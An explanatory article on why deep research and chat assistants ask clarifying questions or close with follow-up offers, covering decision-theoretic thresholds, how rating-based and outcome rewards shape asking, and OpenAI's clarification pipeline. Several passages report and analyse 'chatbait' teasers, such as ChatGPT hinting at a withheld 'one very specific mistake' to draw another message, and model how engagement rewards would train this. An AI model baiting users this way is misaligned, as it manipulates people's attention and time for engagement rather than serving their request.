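# Why deep research and chat assistants ask follow-up questions, and how far the habit comes from training

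## The questions assistants ask and where such habits can come from

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how it continues. A *deep research system*, a product that searches and reads many sources over several minutes and returns a long cited report, often asks the user questions before it starts. An ordinary chat assistant often ends an answer by offering to do more. These habits could come from the model's ability to notice that a request is unclear, training that rewards asking questions, an instruction from the developer, or a separate questioning stage that the developer builds into the product.

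Benson (2025), in *The UX of Deep Research*, describes an extreme case of the first habit. He typed a meaningless string of about fifty characters into OpenAI's deep research feature and asked for a report on it. The system immediately asked what he meant. He insisted that he wanted a report on the string itself, and after 12 minutes of searching, reading about encodings and running code, the system returned a detailed account of why the string had no meaning. In his experience, the system usually asked questions at the start and never midway. He interprets the opening questions as a guard against error, since the research can run to fifty steps or more and a small misunderstanding at the start would spoil all of them.

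The second habit appears in TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*. Its writer asked ChatGPT what a heart valve replacement is. ChatGPT explained it fully, then listed four more things it could explain, including which famous people have had the operation ("there are quite a few"). Although the writer already had everything he needed, he spent the next half hour reading about celebrities.

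### What counts as a clarifying question

A *clarifying question* is one that the assistant asks before it does the work, and whose answer could change the result. The questions Benson was asked were of this kind, because the assistant would have searched differently if he had replied that the string was a part number. An answer can also make the result worse. In one of the ten experiments in *Deep research and fake information*, a blog post by the software vendor Plus AI, the tester told ChatGPT that they preferred small-scale influencers, and the report gave that preference so much weight that it missed the main requirement. Some deep research products have a *clarification step*, a stage for asking such questions before the research begins. The developer may use an *intermediate model* for this step, which is a separate model that questions the user or rewrites the request before the research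 model receives it.

Clarifying questions are useful when a request is *underspecified*, meaning that it fits several readings that call for different answers. In an example from Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), the answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year. In another, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on which of three film versions the user has in mind. The gaps in research requests are slightly different. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had reworded a request after an unsatisfactory report. In 176 of them, the final wording added something missing from the first. Of these 176 original requests, 45% lacked limits of scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked precise technical terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer.

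A *follow-up offer* is a proposal of further work at the end of an answer, such as "Would you like me to make a table?". A *teaser* is a follow-up offer that hints at withheld information to draw another message. In the heart valve answer, three of the four items are plain offers, and the remark about famous patients makes the last one a teaser. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* took a clearer example from a Reddit discussion of March 2026. An answer about a haircut ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make, without naming it. That sentence has no question mark, so a count of questions would miss it. The definition also includes a purpose, which a transcript doesn't show, so anyone who counts teasers has to go by the wording.

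In everyday usage, "follow-up question" covers both requests for information and offers of more help, and this has practical consequences. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, the writer first told ChatGPT not to ask follow-up questions, but it kept making closing offers. It stopped when he forbade it to end a response with a question. Research categories can blur in the same way. *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, by Jung, Mun and colleagues, sorts questions using a scheme that linguists developed for human conversation, with separate classes for requests for information, requests for confirmation, and offers. Yet many of the machine-written questions it counts as requests for information are of the "Would you like to know more about…?" type, which are in substance offers.

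Showing the user a research plan is a borderline case under the definition. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions before the research, and the user can also review and edit a proposed research plan. If the product waits for the user to approve the plan, the plan works like a clarifying question, because it comes before the research and editing it changes the result. It is weaker than a question, though, because the user has to find the gap that a question would point out. If the research starts whether or not the user responds, the plan is only a notice of what the product will do.

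Requests for permission are harder to classify, but they are not clarifying questions in the sense used here. In the October edition of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) imagines a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Asking whether the user wants the files sorted or removed would be a clarifying question, since each answer leads to different work. "May I delete these forty files?" is a request for authorization. The answer determines whether the assistant goes ahead, but not what it should do instead. Such a request can still sometimes reveal that the assistant misread the instruction.

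An answer that states its assumption and invites correction is not a clarifying question either, because the assistant has already done the work. The Model Spec treats the two as alternatives under a single guideline, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Wen and colleagues sort responses into Ask, Assume and Unaware, the last for answers that show no sign of the missing information. When they removed all the key details from the requests in one benchmark, DR Tulu, an open deep research model, asked in 1% of runs and stated an assumption in 51%. Counting only questions would have grouped that 51% with the runs in which the model overlooked the problem.

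### Training stages and the system prompt

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no settled role in a conversation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models complete an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about Florida's governor, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through later stages of training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

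*Fine-tuning*, also called post-training, is any further training of a pretrained model on chosen examples or rewards. It usually has several parts. In one, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects good conversations and trains the model to reproduce the assistant's side of them, token by token. This teaches the model to take its turn in a conversation and roughly what an assistant does in that turn.

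In *preference tuning*, people or another model judge which of two whole responses is better. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those judgements and scores new responses. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert says the effect is largely on style, meaning tone, warmth and format. The judges see a closing offer as part of the response, so training can make it more or less likely along with the rest. OpenAI's own description of the process, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, is similar but has several reward signals instead of one.

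Such a score is a *single-turn reward* when it rates one response without considering how the conversation continues. A *multi-turn reward* depends on how the conversation turns out after the response. Computing it requires answers to the model's questions, which experimenters mostly get from a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user, usually with a hidden goal.

A newer kind of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on task outcomes, rewards the model when a check confirms its result, such as a correct mathematical answer or a program that passes its tests, whether or not anyone likes the response. OpenAI's deep research model had a good deal of this training. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a summary of an interview with the model's developers, says the team trained it end to end on hard browsing tasks instead of scripting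 its steps by hand.

The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. It involves no training, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes. In a passage that *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes, OpenAI says of its efforts against flattery that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than post-training does. Instructions of this general kind have covered questions from early on. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) described a setting called "interactive", on by default, which gave the assistant a chatty style with clarifying questions. If a developer switched it off, the assistant was to return only the requested content. At that time, OpenAI treated clarifying questions, like formatting, as a matter of style that developers could turn off.

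### Three senses of "artefact of training"

A base model continues text, and nearly everything that makes an assistant recognisable, including its politeness and its practice of answering at all, comes from fine-tuning. This includes both asking clarifying questions and answering vague requests without asking. Calling clarifying questions an artefact of training is therefore almost uninformative unless one also specifies which source produced them or whether they serve any purpose.

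Calling an assistant's follow-up questions a habit can mean that the developer adds them outside the model, through the system prompt or a clarification step. It can also mean that they come from the fine-tuning objective and not from an ability to see what is missing, or that the model asks whether or not the answer would matter. These claims are largely independent. For example, a system prompt could tell a model to ask only when a request contradicts itself. The developer would have added that question, but its answer would still matter.

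The easiest of these explanations to test, at least for the developer, is that the question comes from outside the model. The developer can remove the system prompt or the added step, send the same requests, and see whether the questions remain. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial product, so they usually test the model through the API, the programming interface that lets software developers use a model without the chat product around it. For this reason, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking, compares API output with output from the chat interfaces. It points out that researchers almost never test the interfaces people actually use. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports that none of the teasers of March 2026 appeared in runs without a system prompt.

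Questions that persist after the prompt is removed must come from the model. If the questions disappear, the prompt was necessary, but it may not have been the only cause. Training may have given the model a tendency to ask questions that the prompt then triggered, a possibility the post on engagement bait allows for. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the product and the API may not serve the same version of the model.

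The claim about the objective depends on the difference between *ability*, what a model can do when prompted, and *habit*, what it does by default. Su and Cardie measured both in ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families, none newer than GPT-4.1, using 1,000 questions from a collection in which annotators had marked the ambiguous ones. Most models could identify ambiguous questions when told to look for them, often 60 to 80% of the time. But when simply told to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. The 60 to 80% figure somewhat overstates their ability, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous, but they still asked far less often than they could recognise ambiguity. Su and Cardie attribute this gap to rewards that favour direct answers, which is plausible, but they compared finished models and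 did not vary the rewards.

Comparing how often a base model, its supervised version and its final version ask questions can show at which stage the habit appeared or disappeared. Jung and colleagues did this for three model families and found that fine-tuning moved the rate of information-seeking questions in different directions, which is evidence against training having a single effect. However, a change in the rate may reflect a change in ability as well as habit. Lambert's book describes an "elicitation view", in which post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, so a change in asking between stages would be a change of habit. But he expects this view to hold only for light post-training, and frontier developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning. A model that asks more after such training may have become better at noticing missing information. Researchers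 therefore need to measure ability separately at every stage, and the cleanest evidence comes from training one model under two different rewards.

An experimenter can test whether a model asks questions regardless of need by varying how complete the request is and measuring how often the model asks. The rate should fall as requests become more complete if the model asks for a purpose, and stay level if it asks indiscriminately. Wen and colleagues tested incomplete requests on GPT-5.4, which they gave search tools but no hint that details might be missing. Across three benchmarks, it asked in 0 to 2.1% of runs when they had removed only the user's preferences, and in 12.6 to 18.1% when they had removed every key detail. That increase is hard to reconcile with indiscriminate asking. However, they give no rate for complete requests, so we don't know how often the model asks when nothing is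 missing. Its questions also matched need only loosely. Removing the limits of scope significantly lowered the quality of its answers on two of the three benchmarks, yet it asked in at most 1.7% of those runs. The model seems to have responded more to how bare a request looked than to how much the missing detail would affect its answer.

A model can also ask at the right moment and ask something useless. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models under instructions to clarify either asked on every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. To train against this they score the user's reply by how much it helps. If $y$ is the correct answer, $c$ the conversation without the reply and $r$ the reply, the gain is in essence

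$$\log p(y \mid c, r) - \log p(y \mid c),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns. A question whose answer makes no difference earns nothing, however sensible it sounds. The measure needs a known correct answer, which a long research report does not have. The nearest equivalent there is to run the research once with the user's reply and once without it, and to compare the two reports.

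## What different training rewards predict about asking

A question takes the user's time but may prevent a wrong result. If we measure both effects in the same unit, we can work out how often an assistant should ask and how often a given training reward would make it ask. These two frequencies can differ greatly.

### When a question is worth its cost

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard rule from decision theory to assistants built on language models. The value of a question $q$ is

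$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} \Pr(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b).$$

Here $b$ is the assistant's belief, the probability it gives to each thing the user might want. $V(b)$ is the expected usefulness of the best action under that belief, $y$ is a possible reply, and $b_y$ is the belief after that reply. The assistant should ask when $\text{VoI}(q)$ exceeds $C$, the usefulness lost by adding a turn.

Suppose the assistant's leading interpretation of a request is right with probability $p$, a wrong interpretation wastes an amount $L$, and the reply settles the matter completely. Acting at once then loses $(1-p)L$ on average and asking loses $C$, so asking pays when

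$$p < 1 - \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a misreading wastes a 30-minute research run and a question takes one minute, the threshold is $1 - 1/30$, so asking saves time on average unless the assistant is about 97% sure it has understood the request. In a chat, a wrong answer and a question might each take ten seconds. The threshold is then zero, and asking never saves time because the user can correct a wrong answer as quickly as they can reply to a question.

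The result for research is sensitive to both assumptions. If the reply settles the matter only half the time, the threshold falls to about 93%. If the user is away from the desk and doesn't read the question for fifteen minutes, it falls to 50%. But a user who doesn't notice the misreading and relies on the report loses more than half an hour, which raises the threshold.

The confidence threshold for asking depends on the stakes, so an assistant with a fixed threshold will sometimes ask when it shouldn't or fail to ask when it should. Dong and colleagues compared the full calculation with fixed thresholds and other simple rules on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

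People seem to weigh roughly the same things. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?". When the list of drinks was long, participants asked about the customer's preference more often if they were unsure of it. When the list was short, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they were more likely to read out the whole list.

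Chat assistants can also cover every interpretation of a question instead of guessing or asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, asked several models who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from five versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor from the 1947 version. Gemini's direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, although the scoring did not penalise length. The case for asking is stronger in deep research, where covering another interpretation can require a second run, than in chat, where it takes a few sentences.

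Asking first is also less valuable when the user can correct the answer afterwards. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a program, REVOIR, that applies the decision rule, and tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. With Llama-3.1-8B and the loosest limits on message length, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. Under the tightest limits, its questions also fell, from 1.9 to 1.0, but the number of corrections was larger than the drop in questions.

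### What raters' comparisons reward

A question is useful only because of the user's reply, which a single-turn reward leaves out. Suppose a request has two possible interpretations, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the assistant can either answer the likelier one or ask which is meant. If each rater has one interpretation in mind and prefers the direct answer when it fits and the question when it doesn't, raters will prefer the direct answer in 60% of comparisons.

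Developers commonly turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{question} \succ \text{answer}) = \frac{e^{r_q}}{e^{r_q} + e^{r_a}},$$

where the left side is the probability that a rater prefers the question, and $r_q$ and $r_a$ are the scores of the question and the answer. Setting the probability to 0.4 gives

$$r_q - r_a = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.41.$$

Training then raises the expected score while keeping the model close to its starting point. It looks for the policy $\pi$, the model's probabilities over responses, that maximises

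$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts. Lambert derives the best policy for this objective, in which each response has its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For two responses this gives

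$$\frac{\pi(\text{question})}{\pi(\text{answer})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{question})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}\, e^{(r_q - r_a)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model asks half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio is $e^{-4.05}$, or about 0.017, and the trained model asks about 1.7% of the time. So a modest majority among raters can almost eliminate a habit. The value of 0.1 is only illustrative. At $\beta = 1$ the model would still ask 40% of the time, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it would stop asking. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, though they also use raters' preferences as the reward less often.

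More generally, raters of this kind favour the question only when the interpretation being answered is less than 50% likely to be right. That threshold stays the same whatever the stakes, compared with 97% in the research example and zero in the chat example. A model trained on their judgements would therefore ask far too rarely before long research runs, and slightly too often in a quick chat whenever no interpretation is more than 50% likely.

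Comparisons don't measure the stakes because they record which response raters prefer, not by how much. In the research example, a direct answer saves 60% of users one minute but wastes half an hour for the other 40%. Answering directly therefore loses an average of twelve minutes per user, while asking loses one, yet the direct answer wins because more users prefer it. A finer scale would help only if the training used it. Lambert describes early projects in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a binary choice. He also lists as an open question whether the person who compares the responses should be the one who wrote the prompt. A rater who did not write the prompt cannot check the answer against what they meant and may not notice that the request was ambiguous, which would make the clarifying question lose even more often.

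The prediction depends on how raters behave, which a developer can change by telling them to prefer a question when a request is vague. If raters then choose the question in 60% of comparisons, the same formula predicts that the model will ask about 98% of the time. Preference tuning can therefore raise or lower how often a model asks, which fits the mixed results that Jung and colleagues found across model families.

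### Rewards that depend on what happens next

A reward can instead score how the conversation ends. If a question always leads to the right answer, it scores 1.0 averaged over both interpretations, while the direct answer scores 0.6, so the reward favours asking. On a clear request both score 1.0, and either a small penalty for the extra turn or a rule that breaks ties in favour of the direct answer makes answering at once the better choice. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) build their training labels in a similar way in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*.

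How raters' judgments are combined matters as much as whether they see the outcome. Suppose each rater compares the finished conversations, with and without the question, and votes for one. Both end well for the 60% whose interpretation the assistant guessed, while the other 40% prefer the one with the question. If the 60% break their tie in favour of the shorter conversation, the question still loses 60% of the votes, but if they break it at random, it wins 70%. Letting raters see how a conversation ends is therefore not enough to make training favour useful questions, because their votes don't record how much each outcome matters to them.

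Reinforcement learning on task outcomes can discourage questions when the training task has no user to answer them, because a question then earns no reward, while a guess is sometimes right. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to reason and then either ask or answer, asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low". This fits the prediction, but they varied how long the model reasoned, not how OpenAI had trained it.

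A reward for longer conversations works differently from all of these. Suppose users send another message after 50% of responses that end in a question and 30% of those that do not, and each further message earns one point. Ending in a question then earns 0.2 points more on average. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that starts out ending half its responses with a question does so 88% of the time after training. This result does not depend on $p$, so the model would ask about clear requests as often as vague ones. The model also need not withhold its answer, because a follow-up offer after a complete answer can draw the same extra message as a clarifying question, and a teaser may draw more.

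These calculations show whether a reward encourages or discourages asking, but not which reward any laboratory used. A model that rarely asks could have been trained with single-turn ratings, task checks that involve no user, or a reward for the final outcome that heavily penalized taking up the user's time. Zhang and colleagues only "speculate" that single-turn labelling explains why models seldom ask. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, but Lambert points out that outsiders don't know how OpenAI uses it to collect preference data.

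### Assistance games

The rewards above are given for responses or conversations. In an *assistance game*, a human and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. The assistant asks because it is uncertain about that goal, even though asking itself earns no reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who in 2016 called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues later argued for it in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, as an alternative to learning a person's goal first and pursuing it in a separate step.

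In the version that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use for conversations, the shared reward is

$$R = G(s, \theta) - C(a^{\text{user}}, a^{\text{agent}}).$$

The user's goal is $\theta$, the state of the conversation and the world is $s$, and $G$ measures how well the final state serves the goal. $C$ is the burden that the user's and assistant's actions place on the user, who has to read and write messages and may receive wrong answers. A question adds no reward by itself and usually increases $C$. The assistant asks only because a reply can change its belief about $\theta$ and so lead to a final state with a higher $G$, which means it has no reason to ask once it is certain of the goal.

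*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) demonstrates this on a small scale, without any language. A simulated assistant had to find out which objects another player, the principal, wanted collected. In one experiment it learned to move into the principal's field of view, which worked as a question. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and replied by taking one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

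Realistic versions are much harder to solve. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work mostly used around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider an exact solution infeasible for conversation, so REVOIR looks only one step ahead. For factual questions, it has a language model list five things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then proposes five questions, simulates the user's reply to each one under every meaning, and estimates how good its answer would be after each reply. REVOIR asks the best question if the expected quality of the answer, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than if it answered immediately.

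REVOIR is a program built around a model that had no training in when to ask questions. In a simulated household where the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59% of them when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A version of the same model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. At least in this setting, a program around the model could supply the habit of asking that its training had not.

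### Unknown costs, poor questions and users without an answer

All these calculations assume that $C$ is known. REVOIR's tests on factual questions penalized a message only once it passed a word limit, so a short interruption carried no penalty, however badly timed. A deep research product has no known value for $C$, because the user may be watching the screen or may have gone to lunch. That difference alone moved the threshold in the research example from 97% to 50%.

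A poor question burdens the user without any benefit. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) derives the limiting case, in which the information cannot have positive value because the reply changes neither the assistant's belief, nor its permissions, nor the value of any later action. A question can reduce uncertainty and still be poor, because the uncertainty may not affect the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a version of REVOIR that valued only the reduction in uncertainty. Under the most generous limits, with no chance of correction, it asked 9.1 questions per conversation, compared with REVOIR's 5.6, and gave slightly worse answers.

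In theory, ignoring the time and effort of asking, a user's reply cannot make the expected result worse if the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and can still choose what it would have chosen without the reply. Real systems do not always meet both conditions, as Plus AI's influencer test showed.

Simulated users can make questions look more valuable than they are. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave nine people the user's intention and asked them to judge whether answers would have satisfied that user. People accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. This was partly because the simulator caught conflicts with the stated intention that the people let pass, but a reward based on the simulator would still favour questions that many users could have done without.

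Some users cannot answer a follow-up question. REVOIR coped with simulated users who sometimes gave replies such as "I don't remember exactly", even though its internal model of the user did not allow for such replies. Those users still had a definite intention, though. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the usual assumption that the human knows the objective from the start. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. Research requests may often test this assumption, because someone new to a subject may not yet have a view on which period or population matters. If asked to choose, they may pick one more or less at random, and the assistant will then treat that choice as evidence of what they already wanted.

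## What developers say about the questions before deep research

If a separate model asks the questions in a deep research product, the research model's training may have little to do with them. Users can't see how a product divides the work between models, but OpenAI has described how ChatGPT divided it in 2025.

### OpenAI's three steps

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, a deep research request in ChatGPT goes through three steps. First, an intermediate model, such as GPT-4.1, asks the user about preferences, goals or constraints. Next, an intermediate model combines the original request and the user's replies into a longer, more detailed prompt. The research model then works from that prompt.

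Developers who use the research models, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, through the API get only the last step. The models are designed to receive a complete prompt, and OpenAI warns that they "will not ask for additional context or fill in missing information". Developers who want clarifying questions have to build that step themselves, though OpenAI considers it unnecessary when the prompt is already detailed enough.

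This largely settles where the 2025 product's clarifying questions came from. OpenAI added them in a separate step, and without that step the research model started work without asking. The guide is weaker evidence about whether the research model could ask questions, since a model that never asks by default might still ask if a developer told it to.

Benson's April 2025 trial with the meaningless string is one outside observation of this flow, and it fits OpenAI's description. After its opening questions, the system tried one search strategy after another, and its status window showed that it identified each as a failure. It rejected pages that contained only part of the string. A human researcher would probably have gone back to the user and asked where the string came from, but the system continued until it had a report to deliver. A research model that never asks questions would behave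 this way, but so would a single model that the developer allowed to address the user only at the start. The trial cannot distinguish between the two, because Benson could see when the questions came but not which model wrote them.

### The published questioning prompt

OpenAI's tutorial *Introduction to the Deep Research API* includes a prompt developers can use to build their own questioning step. The prompt first instructs the model to ask clarifying questions and not to complete the task yet. Under the eight guidelines that follow, the model should ask only what is necessary to set the scope of the research, considering which information would change the structure, depth or direction of the answer. It should look for missing essentials, such as the time frame, budget or audience, and ask about each one "even if it feels obvious or typical". It must not assume preferences the user has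 not stated. It should choose the three to six questions that would most reduce ambiguity, offer example answers where they help, and sound conversational.

Much of this matches the value-of-information rule, but the prompt doesn't include the option of asking no questions. A model that followed it literally would ask at least three questions even when the user's request was already complete. The developer has to prevent this by deciding when to use the questioning model. ChatGPT probably handled this differently, since Benson got questions "usually" and not always. The tutorial's prompt is a suggestion for developers, and ChatGPT's own instructions may not resemble it closely.

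The tutorial demonstrates the step with the request "help me plan a trip to france". OpenAI first sends this to the rewriting model without asking the user anything. That model is instructed to mark missing essentials as open-ended instead of inventing them, so the research model has to allow for many kinds of trip. OpenAI says this often makes the report wordier, slows the run and uses more tokens. In the second version, the questioning model first asks the user for details. The imagined user replies that they want to spend seven days in Paris and Nice in August with a friend, for under $1,500 without flights, and that they like history, French food and wine, and hiking. The rewriting model can then pass on definite limits. OpenAI expects this to improve the report, but the tutorial doesn't compare the two results.

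The sample code also shows how a clarification step can lose information. It gives the rewriting model only the user's reply, without the original request or the questions. This works because the reply mentions two French cities. If the user had replied "August, two people, under $1,500", the rewriting model's input would not have mentioned France. In ChatGPT, according to the developer guide, the rewriting model gets both the request and the replies.

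Rewriting may also give a reply more weight than the user intended. OpenAI's suggested rewriting prompt makes it "of utmost importance" to include every detail from the user, so a preference mentioned in passing can reach the research model as a requirement. This is one possible explanation for the poor result of Plus AI's influencer test.

### Why OpenAI added the questions

Isa Fulford, who led the deep research product at OpenAI with Josh Tobin, said the questions before research were intentional in an interview that Sequoia Capital recorded about three weeks after the product's launch in February 2025. She explained that the research model gives its best response to a detailed prompt, but people don't naturally put all the details in their first message. Since they would then wait between five and thirty minutes, the team wanted to collect those details at the start. She added that ChatGPT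 might ask a question at the end of a response but usually didn't ask one up front.

Fulford's explanation matches the argument that asking first helps avoid a wasted research run. A wasted run took up users' time and also counted against their monthly limit. In an April 2025 update to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI announced limits of five runs a month for free users and 25 for Plus subscribers, so a misunderstood request used up a fifth of a free user's allowance. OpenAI also described deep research as very compute-intensive, so it had its own financial reason to avoid wasted runs, although Fulford based her explanation on the quality of the response.

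Fulford gave no figures for how often a first request lacks something important, or how often a user's reply changes the report. Wen and colleagues' collection of reworded requests offers some support, since most of the rewordings added missing information. But all of them followed an unsatisfactory report, and ordinary requests could lack information much less often. Fulford had also seen people refine a prompt with o1, an earlier reasoning model, before sending it to deep research, which would leave less to clarify. In a talk that OpenAI (2025) published on its user forum in March, she said that some people loved the questions and others were quite annoyed by them.

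Her account of the training helps explain why the research model needed a separate step. The team fine-tuned a version of o3, OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model at the time. In the forum talk, her colleague Edward Sun described a browsing task in which the model had to find a scientific paper from a particular conference, published between 2018 and 2023, using the affiliations of four of its authors. This takes a lot of searching, but the request is complete and has one correct answer, so there is nothing to ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the training also included open-ended tasks, for which a grading model scored the responses against rubrics. OpenAI's list of the skills the model learned includes searching, clicking, scrolling, interpreting files, using Python and combining information from many websites, but not asking the user questions.

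This training should discourage questions, like other training on task outcomes with no user to reply, and the finished research model did not ask any. That only suggests the training was the cause, because OpenAI does not attribute the behaviour to it and its list of skills may be incomplete.

Tobin's general advice in the interview was to train a model directly for the outcome you want, because "you get what you optimize for". He expected worse results from combining models that had not been trained for the whole task. Yet in his own product, a general chat model asked the clarifying questions before the specially trained model took over. This may have been easier, because a chat model needs only a short prompt to ask questions, while training the research model to ask them would also require a person or a simulator to reply.

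A model separate from the research model probably asked the questions. In the forum talk, a speaker, apparently Fulford, said that GPT-4o asked the clarifying question and that the request then went to the fine-tuned version of o3. When Fulford said in the interview that "the model will ask you questions before starting its research", she was probably using "the model" for the whole product. The developer guide mentions GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have changed the questioning model during 2025, or it may have chosen GPT-4.1 only as a convenient example.

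None of these documents explains whether OpenAI trained the questioning model specifically for this job. Su and Cardie found a gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it, so an instruction to ask, like the one in the tutorial, could be enough to make the model ask without such training. How well it chose its questions would still depend on its earlier training, including any preference tuning it had received as a chat assistant.

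### Plans, switches and limits in other designs

NVIDIA's deep research software has a separate component called the clarifier, which runs before the research and may ask the user to narrow a vague request or specify the type of output. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, a page of NVIDIA's developer documentation, describes the two settings that control it. Setting `enable_clarifier` to `false` removes the step, and `max_turns` limits the number of rounds of clarification. One round can include several questions, since a single message can contain more than one.

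Anyone who runs NVIDIA's software can turn off the added step and compare both the questions and the reports with and without it, which outsiders cannot do on ChatGPT.

Deep research systems can also show the user a plan. In February 2026, OpenAI added an editable research plan to ChatGPT and let users follow and redirect the research while it runs. In the June 2026 version of its help page, OpenAI said that deep research might still ask clarifying questions "alongside a research plan". A plan may reveal a misunderstanding that the system has not noticed and so would not ask about.

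Being able to redirect the research makes an early question less valuable, just as being able to correct an answer did in the tests of REVOIR. But redirecting helps only people who watch the research as it runs. When OpenAI launched deep research, it told users they could step away and wait for a notification. If they do, a wrong assumption in the plan can still waste the whole run.

Google's *Deep Research preview*, a developer page from April 2026, lists "collaborative planning" among the features of Gemini's research agent. The page does not describe the procedure, but the name suggests something closer to ChatGPT's editable plan than to a fixed round of questions. Qwen's deep research system has a built-in clarification module, which researchers have tested alongside OpenAI's.

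OpenAI has put questions at different points in its other products. Its shopping research feature, announced in the *ChatGPT release notes* in November 2025, asks clarifying questions first, then lets the user guide the research with feedback on what it finds. ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that OpenAI released in July 2026, lets users answer questions and change direction while it works.

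OpenAI has presented fewer questions as an improvement in ordinary chat. In its May 2026 release note for GPT-5.5 Instant, it wrote that the model "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". This is consistent with keeping questions before deep research, where a misunderstanding has worse consequences. But it shows that OpenAI adjusts how often its assistants ask questions from one product to another, so deep research is a poor guide to how its chat models behave by default.

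### ChatGPT's deep research since February 2026

The three-step description dates from when deep research ran on o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports that OpenAI moved the feature to GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and announced the change on X. OpenAI's release note of 10 February describes the new plan and controls but does not name the model. OpenAI then scheduled the older deep research mode for removal on 26 March.

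Deep research may no longer use GPT-5.2. On 12 June, OpenAI retired the Instant, Thinking and Pro versions of GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT and moved existing conversations to GPT-5.5. On its help page, OpenAI says only that deep research uses "the latest models" and that users can choose a legacy model. A successor has therefore probably replaced GPT-5.2, but the retirement notice does not establish this, because a product can keep using a model internally after users can no longer select it for chat.

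It is also unclear which model asks the questions. OpenAI's staff and developer guide had connected the clarification step with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI retired both models from ChatGPT on 13 February, three days after the deep research update. In June 2026 the guide still gave GPT-4.1 as an example and described o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research. OpenAI had probably not updated its description of ChatGPT, although the guide remained relevant to developers using the two deep research models through the API.

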